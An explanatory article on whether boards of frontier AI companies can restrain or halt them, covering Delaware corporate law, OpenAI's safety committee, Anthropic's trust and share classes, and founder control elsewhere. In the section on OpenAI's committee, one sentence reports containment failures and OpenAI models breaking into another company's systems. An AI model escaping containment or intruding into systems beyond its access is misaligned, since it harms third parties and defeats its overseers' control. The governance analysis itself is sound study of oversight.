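# Board authority to restrain or halt an AI company on safety grounds

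## What a board is and what stopping an AI company can mean

A board of directors is the group legally in charge of a corporation. It appoints and can dismiss the top managers, including the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. At a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the board can decide whether to put a new model on sale and whether to continue work on the next one. If directors came to think the technology was too dangerous, they could use this authority to restrain the company or, with the stockholders' agreement, to close it.

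AI companies themselves give reasons why a board might want to restrain or halt them. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told prospective investors in October 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). There are few examples, though, of boards acting against the management of such a company. In the best-known case, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within a week.

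### Directors, officers and stockholders

Stockholders (or shareholders) own a corporation and elect its directors. The directors choose the officers, such as the chief executive, who run the business from day to day and hire everyone else. Contrary to common belief, the authority to manage the business belongs to the board alone, according to a textbook on Open Casebook, a website for law teaching materials. A stockholder who thinks a product is unsafe can vote for different directors, sue the present ones or sell his shares, but he cannot order the company to withdraw the product.

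In the United States, these rules come from state law, which for OpenAI, Anthropic and most other large American companies means Delaware law. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law (*Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*), the board either manages the corporation's "business and affairs" or directs the people who do. In practice, directors delegate nearly everything to the officers, but they can take back what they have delegated, including the decision to release a model.

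A company can depart from this default rule. Its certificate of incorporation (or charter), the founding document it files with the state, may give some of the board's powers to someone else. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code also allows a corporation to make contracts with its stockholders despite section 141(a), so a promise to an investor may narrow what the board can do. A director who wants to know whether the board can stop something therefore has to read the charter and the investor contracts along with the statute.

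A board acts by voting. Unless the charter or the bylaws (the company's internal rules) require more, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present can pass a resolution. On a board of seven, the size of Anthropic's, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can pass a resolution. The board can act without a meeting only if all the directors consent in writing. If the chief executive is also a director, the others therefore have to call a meeting to dismiss him, because he can refuse to sign a written consent. The board may delegate most of its powers to a committee of a few directors, and a charter may give some directors more votes than others.

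Stockholders can normally remove any director, with or without cause, by a majority of the shares entitled to vote. But if the charter lets one class of shares elect certain directors, only holders of that class can remove those directors without cause, an exception that AI companies have used. A company can therefore have directors whom its ordinary investors do not elect and cannot remove without cause. Such directors are mission directors if their role is to protect the company's stated purpose.

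A controlling stockholder is a person or group with enough votes to choose the directors, and so to replace a board that resists. Delaware defines the term for transactions where such a holder has a conflict of interest. The definition covers anyone with a majority of the votes, anyone with the right to choose most of the board, and anyone with at least a third of the votes who also has comparable power over the board and the management. An organisation that owns little or no valuable stock can therefore qualify if it has the right to choose most of the board.

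Directors owe the corporation fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and those it serves. They must inform themselves before they decide and put the corporation's interests before their own. If they do both in good faith, courts will normally defer to their decision, even if it turns out badly. This presumption is called the business judgment rule. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's guide for lay readers, describes the rule as central to Delaware corporate law and lists hiring and firing executives among the decisions it protects.

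A nonprofit corporation serves a purpose, such as charity or research, and has no owners who expect a return. Its directors still owe duties of care and loyalty, and Delaware courts judge their conduct by standards developed in business cases, according to a legal analysis in LegalTech News. Many nonprofits also have no voting members, so nobody outside the board can vote the directors out.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Delaware created the form in 2013. In an ordinary corporation, directors may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so also serves the stockholders' financial interests, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control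 Transaction* (2026) explains. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's commercial company has been one since October 2025.

### Measures that count as stopping

"Halting" an AI company can mean quite different acts by its board. A company first trains a model by running very large amounts of data through many computers, usually for weeks or months. It then tests the model and offers it to users over the internet. The model is a file of numbers that stays on the company's computers whether or not anyone outside can use it. A board can step in at any of these points, or it can act on the company as a whole.

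| Measure | What it does | Who must agree under Delaware's default rules |
|---|---|---|
| Release hold | Keeps a finished model from users for the time being | The board |
| Restricted access | Lets only some users have the model, or only some of its functions | The board |
| Training pause | Stops or slows the building of a model; existing products may stay on sale | The board |
| Dismissal of the chief executive | Puts someone else in charge; stops no work by itself | The board |
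| Sale of all or nearly all assets | Passes the models and the business to a new owner | The board and holders of a majority of the outstanding stock |
| Winding up | Ends the business and distributes what is left | A majority of the whole board and holders of a majority of the outstanding stock |

A release hold and a training pause address different dangers. A release hold prevents outsiders from misusing a model by keeping it from them. If the worry is the model's own behaviour, or theft of the model file, a hold leaves much of the danger in place, because the company still has the model and its staff can go on using it, and may well be using it to build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, took the core of Anthropic's business plan to be "closing the loop", or using AI to make better AI. At a company with such a plan,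 a board could withhold every new model from the public without slowing the research at all. A training pause, by contrast, does nothing about a model that is already on sale. A board worried about both kinds of danger would have to order both measures.

A board can dismiss the chief executive, but this changes what the company does only through the successor's decisions. It also may not remove that person from the board. The directors can take away the office, subject to the bylaws, but in a stock corporation the stockholders elect the board, and directors cannot ordinarily vote a colleague off. A dismissed chief executive who is also a director may therefore keep the board seat. OpenAI's directors did not face this limit in 2023 because theirs was a nonprofit board and, according to LegalTech News, had the legal power to remove Sam Altman as both chief executive and director.

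A board needs stockholder approval to sell all or substantially all of the company's assets. Section 271, in Delaware Code's *Subchapter X. Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, requires the board to call a stockholders' meeting with at least 20 days' notice and win a majority of the outstanding stock, so unvoted shares in effect count as votes against. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to read an exception for insolvent companies into the section, as Stradley Ronon's *Shareholder Approval Is Required Under Delaware Law* recounts. The board can still call off a sale after the stockholders approve it. A sale is a doubtful safety measure anyway, because the buyer gets the models and may carry on with them.

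Dissolution, or winding up, begins with a resolution passed by a majority of the whole board, so a board of seven needs four votes even if some directors are absent. A majority of the outstanding stock must then agree. Stockholders can also dissolve the company without the directors, but only if everyone entitled to vote consents in writing. A nonprofit without voting members can dissolve by a board vote alone, but this ends only the nonprofit. A business under it that has other stockholders would need its own vote. No court has to approve a dissolution, but afterwards a creditor, stockholder, director or anyone else with good cause can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company disputes, to put a trustee or receiver in charge.

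A dissolved company continues to exist for at least three years to settle lawsuits, pay debts and dispose of its property, but it is not allowed to carry on its old business. An AI company's most valuable property would probably include its trained models. Unless the directors arranged otherwise, winding up could transfer the dangerous models to another owner, defeating the purpose of closing the company.

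The measures a board can take alone are also the faster ones. A board can put a hold on a release in one meeting. Selling or dissolving a listed company takes at least weeks and happens in public, and a controlling stockholder can block it.

### Why some founders did not want investors in command

In most technology startups, investors end up controlling the board. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, usually ask for board seats to protect a risky investment and often hold most of the votes between them. Through the board, they can hire and fire senior management and decide whether to sell the company. At one startup from the court cases the paper cites, the venture firm Sequoia eventually owned 60% and the founder 3%.

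OpenAI's early backers believed that a plain profit motive could get in the way of developing AI safely and for everyone's benefit, so they began with a nonprofit. When donations no longer covered the cost of computers and staff, OpenAI set up a business under the nonprofit in 2019. It limited by contract what investors and employees could earn from the business, and told them that the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge, and it had no investor representatives when it dismissed Altman.

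Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* starts from the economic concept of externalities, which are costs or benefits that a transaction brings to people who never agreed to it, as when a factory pollutes a river. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public cannot. Anthropic expected AI's effects on the public to be larger than those of any earlier technology, up to "fundamental threats to humanity". Yet only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so the pressure on directors comes almost entirely from people with a financial interest. The public benefit corporation form permits directors to weigh the public's interest but gives the public no way to make them do so.

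Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who choose a majority of its directors. The company called the trust an experiment. It intended the trust for extreme events and did not expect it to intervene in ordinary business decisions, where the company saw little conflict between safety and profit.

Few other companies have copied these designs. In a paper reported by Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter count only three for-profit businesses that ever had guardians of a mission with power to override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. They note that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did not adopt the arrangement at the AI companies they founded after leaving OpenAI. Fried objects that people whom investors cannot easily remove may do great damage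 to the business and still fail to protect the mission. He thinks OpenAI's directors did this in 2023, since the board members most concerned about safety lost their seats and Altman kept his post.

### November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, three years and two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The company had raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It was the largest initial public offering ever, and Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) discussed the listing and the dismissal together and asked who at such a company actually has the power to say no.

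A listing makes that question more important because it changes who bears the loss. Anthropic's owners used to be its founders, its staff and investors who had negotiated their terms. Now anyone can buy the shares, including pension funds, and the share price would react within minutes to news of a training pause. The listing did not give these new owners control, however. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for the offering, the LTBT elects a majority of the directors and the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Public investors therefore bear much of the cost of a stop but cannot order or prevent one. OpenAI may soon be in a similar position, since Gioino described it as heading for a listing.

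### Right, ability and willingness

Whether a board "can" stop an AI company has more than one meaning, and the evidence for each is different.

The legal right to stop depends on statutes, charters and contracts, and reading them often settles whether it exists. OpenAI has an unusually explicit arrangement, in which a memorandum with California's attorney general gives the safety committee of its nonprofit the authority to halt a model's release. Anthropic's position is less clear. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in the prospectus for leaving such decisions to the board. The lack of an explicit mandate matters less than it may seem to, because under section 141(a) the board keeps any power that the charter does not place elsewhere.

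In practice, whether a stop holds depends on people who have no vote. Staff have to carry out the order, and they can resign. Investors and suppliers of computing power can withdraw or help the work continue elsewhere. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss its chief executive, but more than 90% of the employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, the company's largest investor. A LegalTech News article by lawyers concluded that one should never "confuse legal control with actual power". A right that collapses within days of its first use is a weak safeguard, and a more carefully drafted charter would not have changed the outcome.

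Willingness is whether directors who have the right and the ability to stop the company would give the order. The 2023 dismissal is weak evidence of willingness because accounts of the motive differ. Gioino mentions reports that safety concerns played a part, while Stokel-Walker notes that the independent review that followed attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust. Money may also impair directors' judgement. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that many of the OpenAI nonprofit's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

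A director with no financial stake in the company could still refuse to halt it, for safety reasons. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers in designing the trust, describes the founders' belief that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A director who holds that belief will expect a long pause to let less careful rivals take the lead. The prospectus seems to take a similar position. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

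## Who holds the power to stop at the leading AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep ordinary investors from choosing most of the directors. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit can block the release of a model by itself. At Anthropic, a trust chooses most of the directors, and normally only those directors or management can order a stop. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders have most of the votes and can replace a director who resists them.

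### OpenAI's agreement with California

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit above the business, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, let the plan go ahead in return for written commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the commitments made to California, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same ones for Delaware.

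Under paragraph 2, the foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the commercial company's directors as long as the foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N. The board can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole", so other stockholders may be able to remove them too. Only the foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares. Under paragraph 7, the company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets or, in most cases, issue new shares that vote on directors. A stock market listing alone would therefore not end the foundation's control.

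Under Paragraph 8, the company's charter must require directors to decide "safety and security issues" based only on the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. This rule is unusually strong, because directors of an ordinary PBC have to balance investors' financial interests against the public's interest. A director who votes to hold back a model does not have to show that the delay is worth its cost to investors.

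The rule has two gaps. The memorandum does not define a safety and security issue, and many business decisions, such as a launch date or a military contract, are partly about safety. The mission also does not always require caution. A director who considers only the mission can vote to release a model because they expect it to speed up medical research.

Paragraphs 9 and 11 give the power to stop to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety practices in model development and deployment. Paragraph 9 provides for a contract that will give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. Under paragraph 11, it can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee does not have to show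 that anyone broke a rule.

The committee's power to order a training pause is less clear. Its oversight covers development, and a decision to keep training a dangerous model is surely an action relating to safety. But the phrase "up to and including" suggests that halting a release is the strongest measure the committee has. The contract might settle this, but OpenAI has not published it. A director who wanted to pause training would have a stronger basis for doing so through the commercial company's board.

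Paragraphs 10 and 14 are meant to keep some of the foundation's directors off the company's board. The committee's chair must be a director of the foundation and may not be a director of the company. The chair may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year of the reorganisation, at least one more director had to serve only on the foundation's board. The other directors may sit on both boards.

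The memorandum does not mention dismissing the chief executive, so the usual rule applies and the company's board decides. If that board refused to dismiss him, the foundation could replace its members with people who would. The SSC has no such power. Its position depends on the foundation's board, since a board normally chooses the members of its committees. The foundation must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but paragraph 11 does not require his consent.

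### Management decides first

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) comes in late when the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal staff group, the Safety Advisory Group, first determines which threats matter, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Management then decides whether to release the model. The SSC can review that decision and overrule it.

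This order gives management considerable influence even if the committee makes the final decision. Management decides when a model is ready for review, and its staff produce most of the evidence. By the time directors see a model, the company may have promised it to customers and reserved the computers to run it.

The framework is also out of date, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. OpenAI last revised it in April 2025, before the reorganisation. It does not reflect the SSC's move to a separate nonprofit or the committee's power under the memorandum to stop a deployment. It also does not set out safeguards for models that reach the "critical" level of capability, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level.

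OpenAI then rated Astra, a model it had not yet released, as having critical cyber capabilities. In August 2026 it announced that it would slow its training while it adopted new safeguards, and it paused some training and evaluation work. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. This was a real training pause at a frontier AI company, though it was short and partial. There is no public sign that the SSC ordered it.

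In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the first. It leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capability, and it applies mainly to models that outsiders can use. But it is the one that exposes OpenAI to penalties under California law if the company breaks it. The first document's stricter promises, including the one to stop development, depend much more on whether management and the SSC choose to keep them.

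### What the committee has done with its power

Most of what is known about the SSC's record comes from testimony in May 2026 by its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, it delayed a model by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

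The committee has used its authority to delay releases, which is better evidence of its power than the wording of a memorandum. But Kolter described these as requests, although the committee can impose requirements. Management has not pushed back, so nobody has found out what would happen if it refused. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that caused little disruption. OpenAI has not said which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or why they happened.

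Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job. Its members are all part-time directors, and the lawyers found no public evidence that the foundation has staff to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. The lawyers also could not tell whether the committee knew of earlier containment failures before some of OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the commercial company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so his words may be weaker evidence of neglect than the lawyers suggest.

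The foundation can fix a lack of staff. Paragraph 13 of the California Attorney General's memorandum requires the company to lend the foundation, free of charge, the employees and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. If the SSC has no staff of its own, that is most likely because the foundation has not insisted on any.

The overlap between the boards is harder to fix. In September 2026 Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Every other member of his committee was a director of the business that wanted to release the models, and together they could outvote him. The two newest directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July, and both run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. All these directors must disregard financial considerations when they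 decide on safety, and those on both boards must take yearly training on their duties. But they also spend much of their time on the company's revenue and plans, and a training course is unlikely to undo the effect of that.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was appointed in September 2026. He adds the kind of expertise the lawyers had asked for, but his appointment does not give the committee a staff. The deadline for a second director who serves only the foundation was in late October.

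### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's safeguard depends mainly on who elects its directors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock, three of which exist only to allocate votes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | General stockholder matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
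| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

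The board has seven seats, and the trust elects four of them. Before the listing, common stockholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of preferred stock, the kind venture investors usually buy, elected Yasmin Razavi. These details come from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. Since the listing, the founders' Class F share has had the deciding vote on those three seats.

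Class F gives the founders far more votes than their ownership stake would. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), they own about 240 million Class A shares each. Based on the article's other figures, the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but they could give away that much without losing any of their 50.1% of the votes, and the company cannot dilute that share by issuing more stock.

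The founders can use this power only if most of them agree. Otherwise, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A holders decide the matter. A serious dispute about safety could well divide the founders, which would give investors more influence than the 50.1% figure suggests. Class F disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms. New stockholders would therefore need longer to take over the seats they elect.

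The trust has five trustee seats, and Lichtenberg found four filled in October 2026. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and the trustees' backgrounds support that view. Trustees who are not experts may find it hard to judge whether their directors are right to worry about a model.

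*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), taken from the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. These accounts can both be true, because the trustees cannot order Anthropic to withdraw a model but can elect directors who will do so and remove any who refuse. The trustees must also approve certain risk reports.

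### One vote at Anthropic

Suppose a director at Anthropic proposes a hold on releasing a finished model, and all seven directors attend the vote. If the four directors elected by the trust vote for the hold, it passes even if the other three vote against it. The founders' 50.1% would not affect the result, because the Class F share carries votes only at stockholders' meetings. The same four directors could also dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but he would remain a director because the trust does not fill his seat.

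Now suppose one of the trust's four board seats is empty, as one was in early October 2026 because the trust had not replaced Jay Kreps, who resigned in May. The vote is then three to three. A resolution needs a majority of the directors present, so the hold fails and the release goes ahead. The three opponents could also prevent the meeting by staying away, because the trust's three remaining directors are one short of a quorum.

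The prospectus allows for this situation. The trust's directors make up a majority of the board's "authorized members", meaning all its seats, filled or vacant. But the charter that Anthropic filed for the listing sets additional approval requirements for one of the trust's seats, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. If someone else can refuse the trust's candidate for that seat, the trust can count on only three of the seven directors.

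Before the listing, the charter also let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If he opposed the hold in this example, his casting vote would change nothing, because a tied proposal fails anyway. But if a release needed the board's approval, three directors could normally block it by voting against it, and the chief executive could override them with his casting vote. He would presumably have a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal and lose the casting vote, but he would still keep his job if the other votes were tied.

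It is unclear whether the tie-breaking vote survived the listing. Anthropic prepared a new charter for the listing, and the summary on the prospectus's cover describes the powers of each class of stock but does not mention a tie-breaking vote. This is only weak evidence that the vote is gone, since a short summary could easily leave it out. A director can check the charter now in force. The trustees can avoid the problem more simply by keeping all four seats filled.

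### Overruling the trust

Anthropic intended a large enough majority of stockholders to act as a check on the trustees, as Morley and colleagues explained in 2023. The majority required would grow as the company gained experience with the trust and the technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call this a "kill switch" that lets investors remove the trust. They argue that Anthropic may have adopted it because of the risk of installing guardians who can override investors.

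Anthropic's charter before the listing did not contain a way to overrule the trustees. It allowed the trust's share to convert into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and the support of large majorities of several other classes of stock. loops concluded from this that any way of overruling the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which was secret at the time. Anthropic has since filed that agreement with its prospectus.

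Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is well protected against outside investors but much less so against the people who work at Anthropic. A safety stop could easily set the board against management and staff, who would lose money and see their work shelved. OpenAI's employees defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and on his reading they could also help the founders win a formal vote. Many employees might instead support a stop, since Anthropic recruits people who worry about AI, but the trustees could not count on that.

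The trustees, Anthropic itself and the founders' company can all enforce the trust agreement. According to Sharma, other stockholders can do so only if, alone or as a group, they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year and keep them until the lawsuit ends. The 10% calculation leaves out the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own.

Very few investors could meet this test. A tenth of the whole company was worth about $150 billion at the listing. A tenth of the voting stock costs less, since Class N shares have no votes, but is still an enormous holding. Nobody who first bought shares in the November 2026 offering can qualify before November 2027. Investors may still have other legal remedies, as Sharma notes. But in practice, the company and its founders, whom the trust is supposed to check, would be best placed to sue if the trustees neglected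 their duties.

### Who signs off a release at Anthropic

Most decisions about a model never reach a divided board. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a staff group that looks for dangerous abilities, analyses each model before release for skills that would help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee this work. According to KSL, the committee's members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected Narasimhan and apparently Liddell.

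Under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic writes Risk Reports that assess dangers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether an assessment is adequate and on the resulting plans to develop or deploy models. This is only a company policy and does not remove the board's authority under Delaware law to overrule them, but the two executives' decision stands unless the directors act.

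The policy makes one exception. Both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' AI already poses. Requiring outside approval here is sensible, because any company in a race can argue that its rivals would build the same thing anyway. The requirement also gives the trust a direct veto. If one board seat were empty and the chief executive could break ties, he might get such a report through the board, but the trustees could still reject it.

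The exception depends on someone recognising that it applies. Management will probably judge first how heavily a report relies on the comparison with rivals, and Sharma suggests that investors ask who ensures that the company gets the required approvals before proceeding. OpenAI's SSC can halt a release whatever argument management used, whereas Anthropic's policy requires approval from people outside management only for this kind of argument, although the board may intervene at any time.

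### Founders' votes at other companies

The boards of Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX all have the ordinary power to delay a product or dismiss a chief executive, but they differ in who can replace the directors afterwards.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls about 60% of its votes through special shares, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Meta's directors could vote to hold back a model against his wishes, or even dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them with directors who would reverse the decision. In effect, the board can delay him and make the disagreement public.

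At Alphabet, which owns Google, the co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes through shares with ten votes each. Neither is chief executive, so the board could dismiss the chief executive and the founders would still control the company. A stop that both founders supported would be very hard for anyone else to undo.

xAI is now part of SpaceX, where Deccan Chronicle reports that a similar share structure gives the founder and chief executive, Elon Musk, significant voting power. Any decision of SpaceX's board to restrain xAI would be a decision against its own chief executive and most powerful stockholder.

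Microsoft has a single class of common stock and no controlling stockholder. Its board is the freest of these four to resist a chief executive, because no one person can replace the directors. But the directors have no special duty to put safety first, and investors who opposed a stop could campaign to elect a different board.

Founder control has become common among companies that sell shares to the public. In 2025, 41% of American listings had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. A founder with a majority of the votes can ignore investors who object to a safety pause, but can also overrule directors who want one.

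The table below shows who holds each power. For companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic, it gives the ordinary position under company law.

| Company | Who may order a release hold | Who may dismiss the chief executive | Who may replace the people who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Management, the commercial company's board or the SSC | The commercial company's board | The foundation's board, which appoints and can remove the company's directors and controls the SSC |
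| Anthropic | Management or the board; the trust can also refuse to approve certain Risk Reports | The board, with four votes if all seven directors attend | The trust for four directors and, in most cases, the founders for three; founders and employees together can overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Meta | Management or the board | The board | Mark Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet | Management or the board | The board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree |
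| Microsoft | Management or the board | The board | A majority of stockholders, none of whom has control |
| xAI | Management or SpaceX's board | SpaceX's board, for SpaceX's chief executive | SpaceX's stockholders, among whom Elon Musk has significant voting power |

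## Whether the law lets directors put safety before profit

Directors with enough votes to stop a release must act within their fiduciary duties, and a stockholder who loses money can sue them for breaching those duties. In Delaware, such a suit would probably fail against a careful board, whatever the company's legal form. The legal form has more effect on which reasons directors can safely give for their decision. In an ordinary corporation, directors who say they harmed the company to protect the public take a legal risk that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) or a nonprofit largely avoid.

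### The business judgment rule

Delaware judges distinguish between the standard of conduct, which is how directors ought to behave, and the standard of review, which is how closely a court will check them (Laster, 2024, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Delaware Court of Chancery). Directors ought to be careful and loyal. The usual standard of review is the business judgment rule, under which the court does not ask whether the decision was right.

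The court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the company. A stockholder who sues has to overcome this presumption with facts.

A shareholder who sues can try to show a conflict of interest, meaning that too many of the directors who approved the decision had a personal stake in it. This would be difficult after a safety stop, because directors who own shares lose money along with the other shareholders. A director with a large stake in a rival would be easier to challenge. LegalTech News mentioned another possible motive, that OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman to entrench themselves in office, but knew of no report that any of them stood to gain personally.

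Delaware wrote standards for directors' independence into its statute in 2025, according to Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Section 144 Safe Harbor Amendments*. The same law protects some transactions in which a director has an interest, such as those approved by informed directors who have no interest in them. The state's supreme court upheld these protections in February 2026, as Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) reports. A board that expects a lawsuit over a decision to halt work can similarly leave any conflicted director out of the vote.

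The stockholder can also try to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knowingly acted for some purpose other than the company's good or knowingly broke the law. Or he can try to show that they were grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves, which requires much more than an ordinary mistake. In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found gross negligence by the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, who had approved its sale at a two-hour meeting without a valuation study and without reading the merger agreement.

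An AI board that cancelled a launch after one alarming phone call could have the same problem. It would be much safer legally if the directors had first read the test results, questioned the people who ran the tests and asked what a delay would cost. Delaware courts also look favourably on boards that consult competent, independent advisers, according to LegalTech News. The publication doubted that OpenAI's directors had properly considered the relevant information before they dismissed Altman.

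If the stockholder cannot overcome the presumption, the court upholds the decision unless no rational business purpose could explain it. If the stockholder does overcome it, the directors usually have to prove that the decision was entirely fair to the company. They may still win, but only after an expensive trial. The rule is valuable to directors largely because it lets judges dismiss weak cases before trial.

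The rule protects a decision to launch in the same way. If informed directors without a conflict decide to accept a serious risk to the public, a court will normally defer to them too. (Their liability for failing to watch for danger is a separate matter.)

### Exculpation clauses

Directors who breach their duty of care seldom have to pay damages. After the Trans Union case, Delaware added section 102(b)(7) to its corporation law, which lets a company's charter exculpate directors, or free them from damages for careless decisions. Most large companies have such a clause. It cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal gain. It also applies only to damages, so a stockholder can still ask a court to order the board to act or to stop acting.

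If directors hold back a model because they grossly misread a safety test, an exculpation clause shields them from damages, even if the delay cost the company billions. To seek damages from them, a stockholder has to allege disloyalty or bad faith. If no director had a conflict of interest, the stockholder's best argument is that the directors were not trying to serve the company at all. Whether that argument works depends on whom the law requires directors to serve.

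### The argument from shareholder value

Some lawyers argue that directors of an ordinary corporation must maximise shareholder value. Applied to a safety stop, the argument runs as follows:

1. Directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and to nobody else.
2. Stockholders entrust directors with money, so the interest that directors must protect is the value of the shares.
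3. Directors must therefore try to increase that value, and may help other people only as a means of doing so.
4. A safety stop lowers the value of the shares in order to protect other people.
5. A safety stop is therefore a breach of duty.

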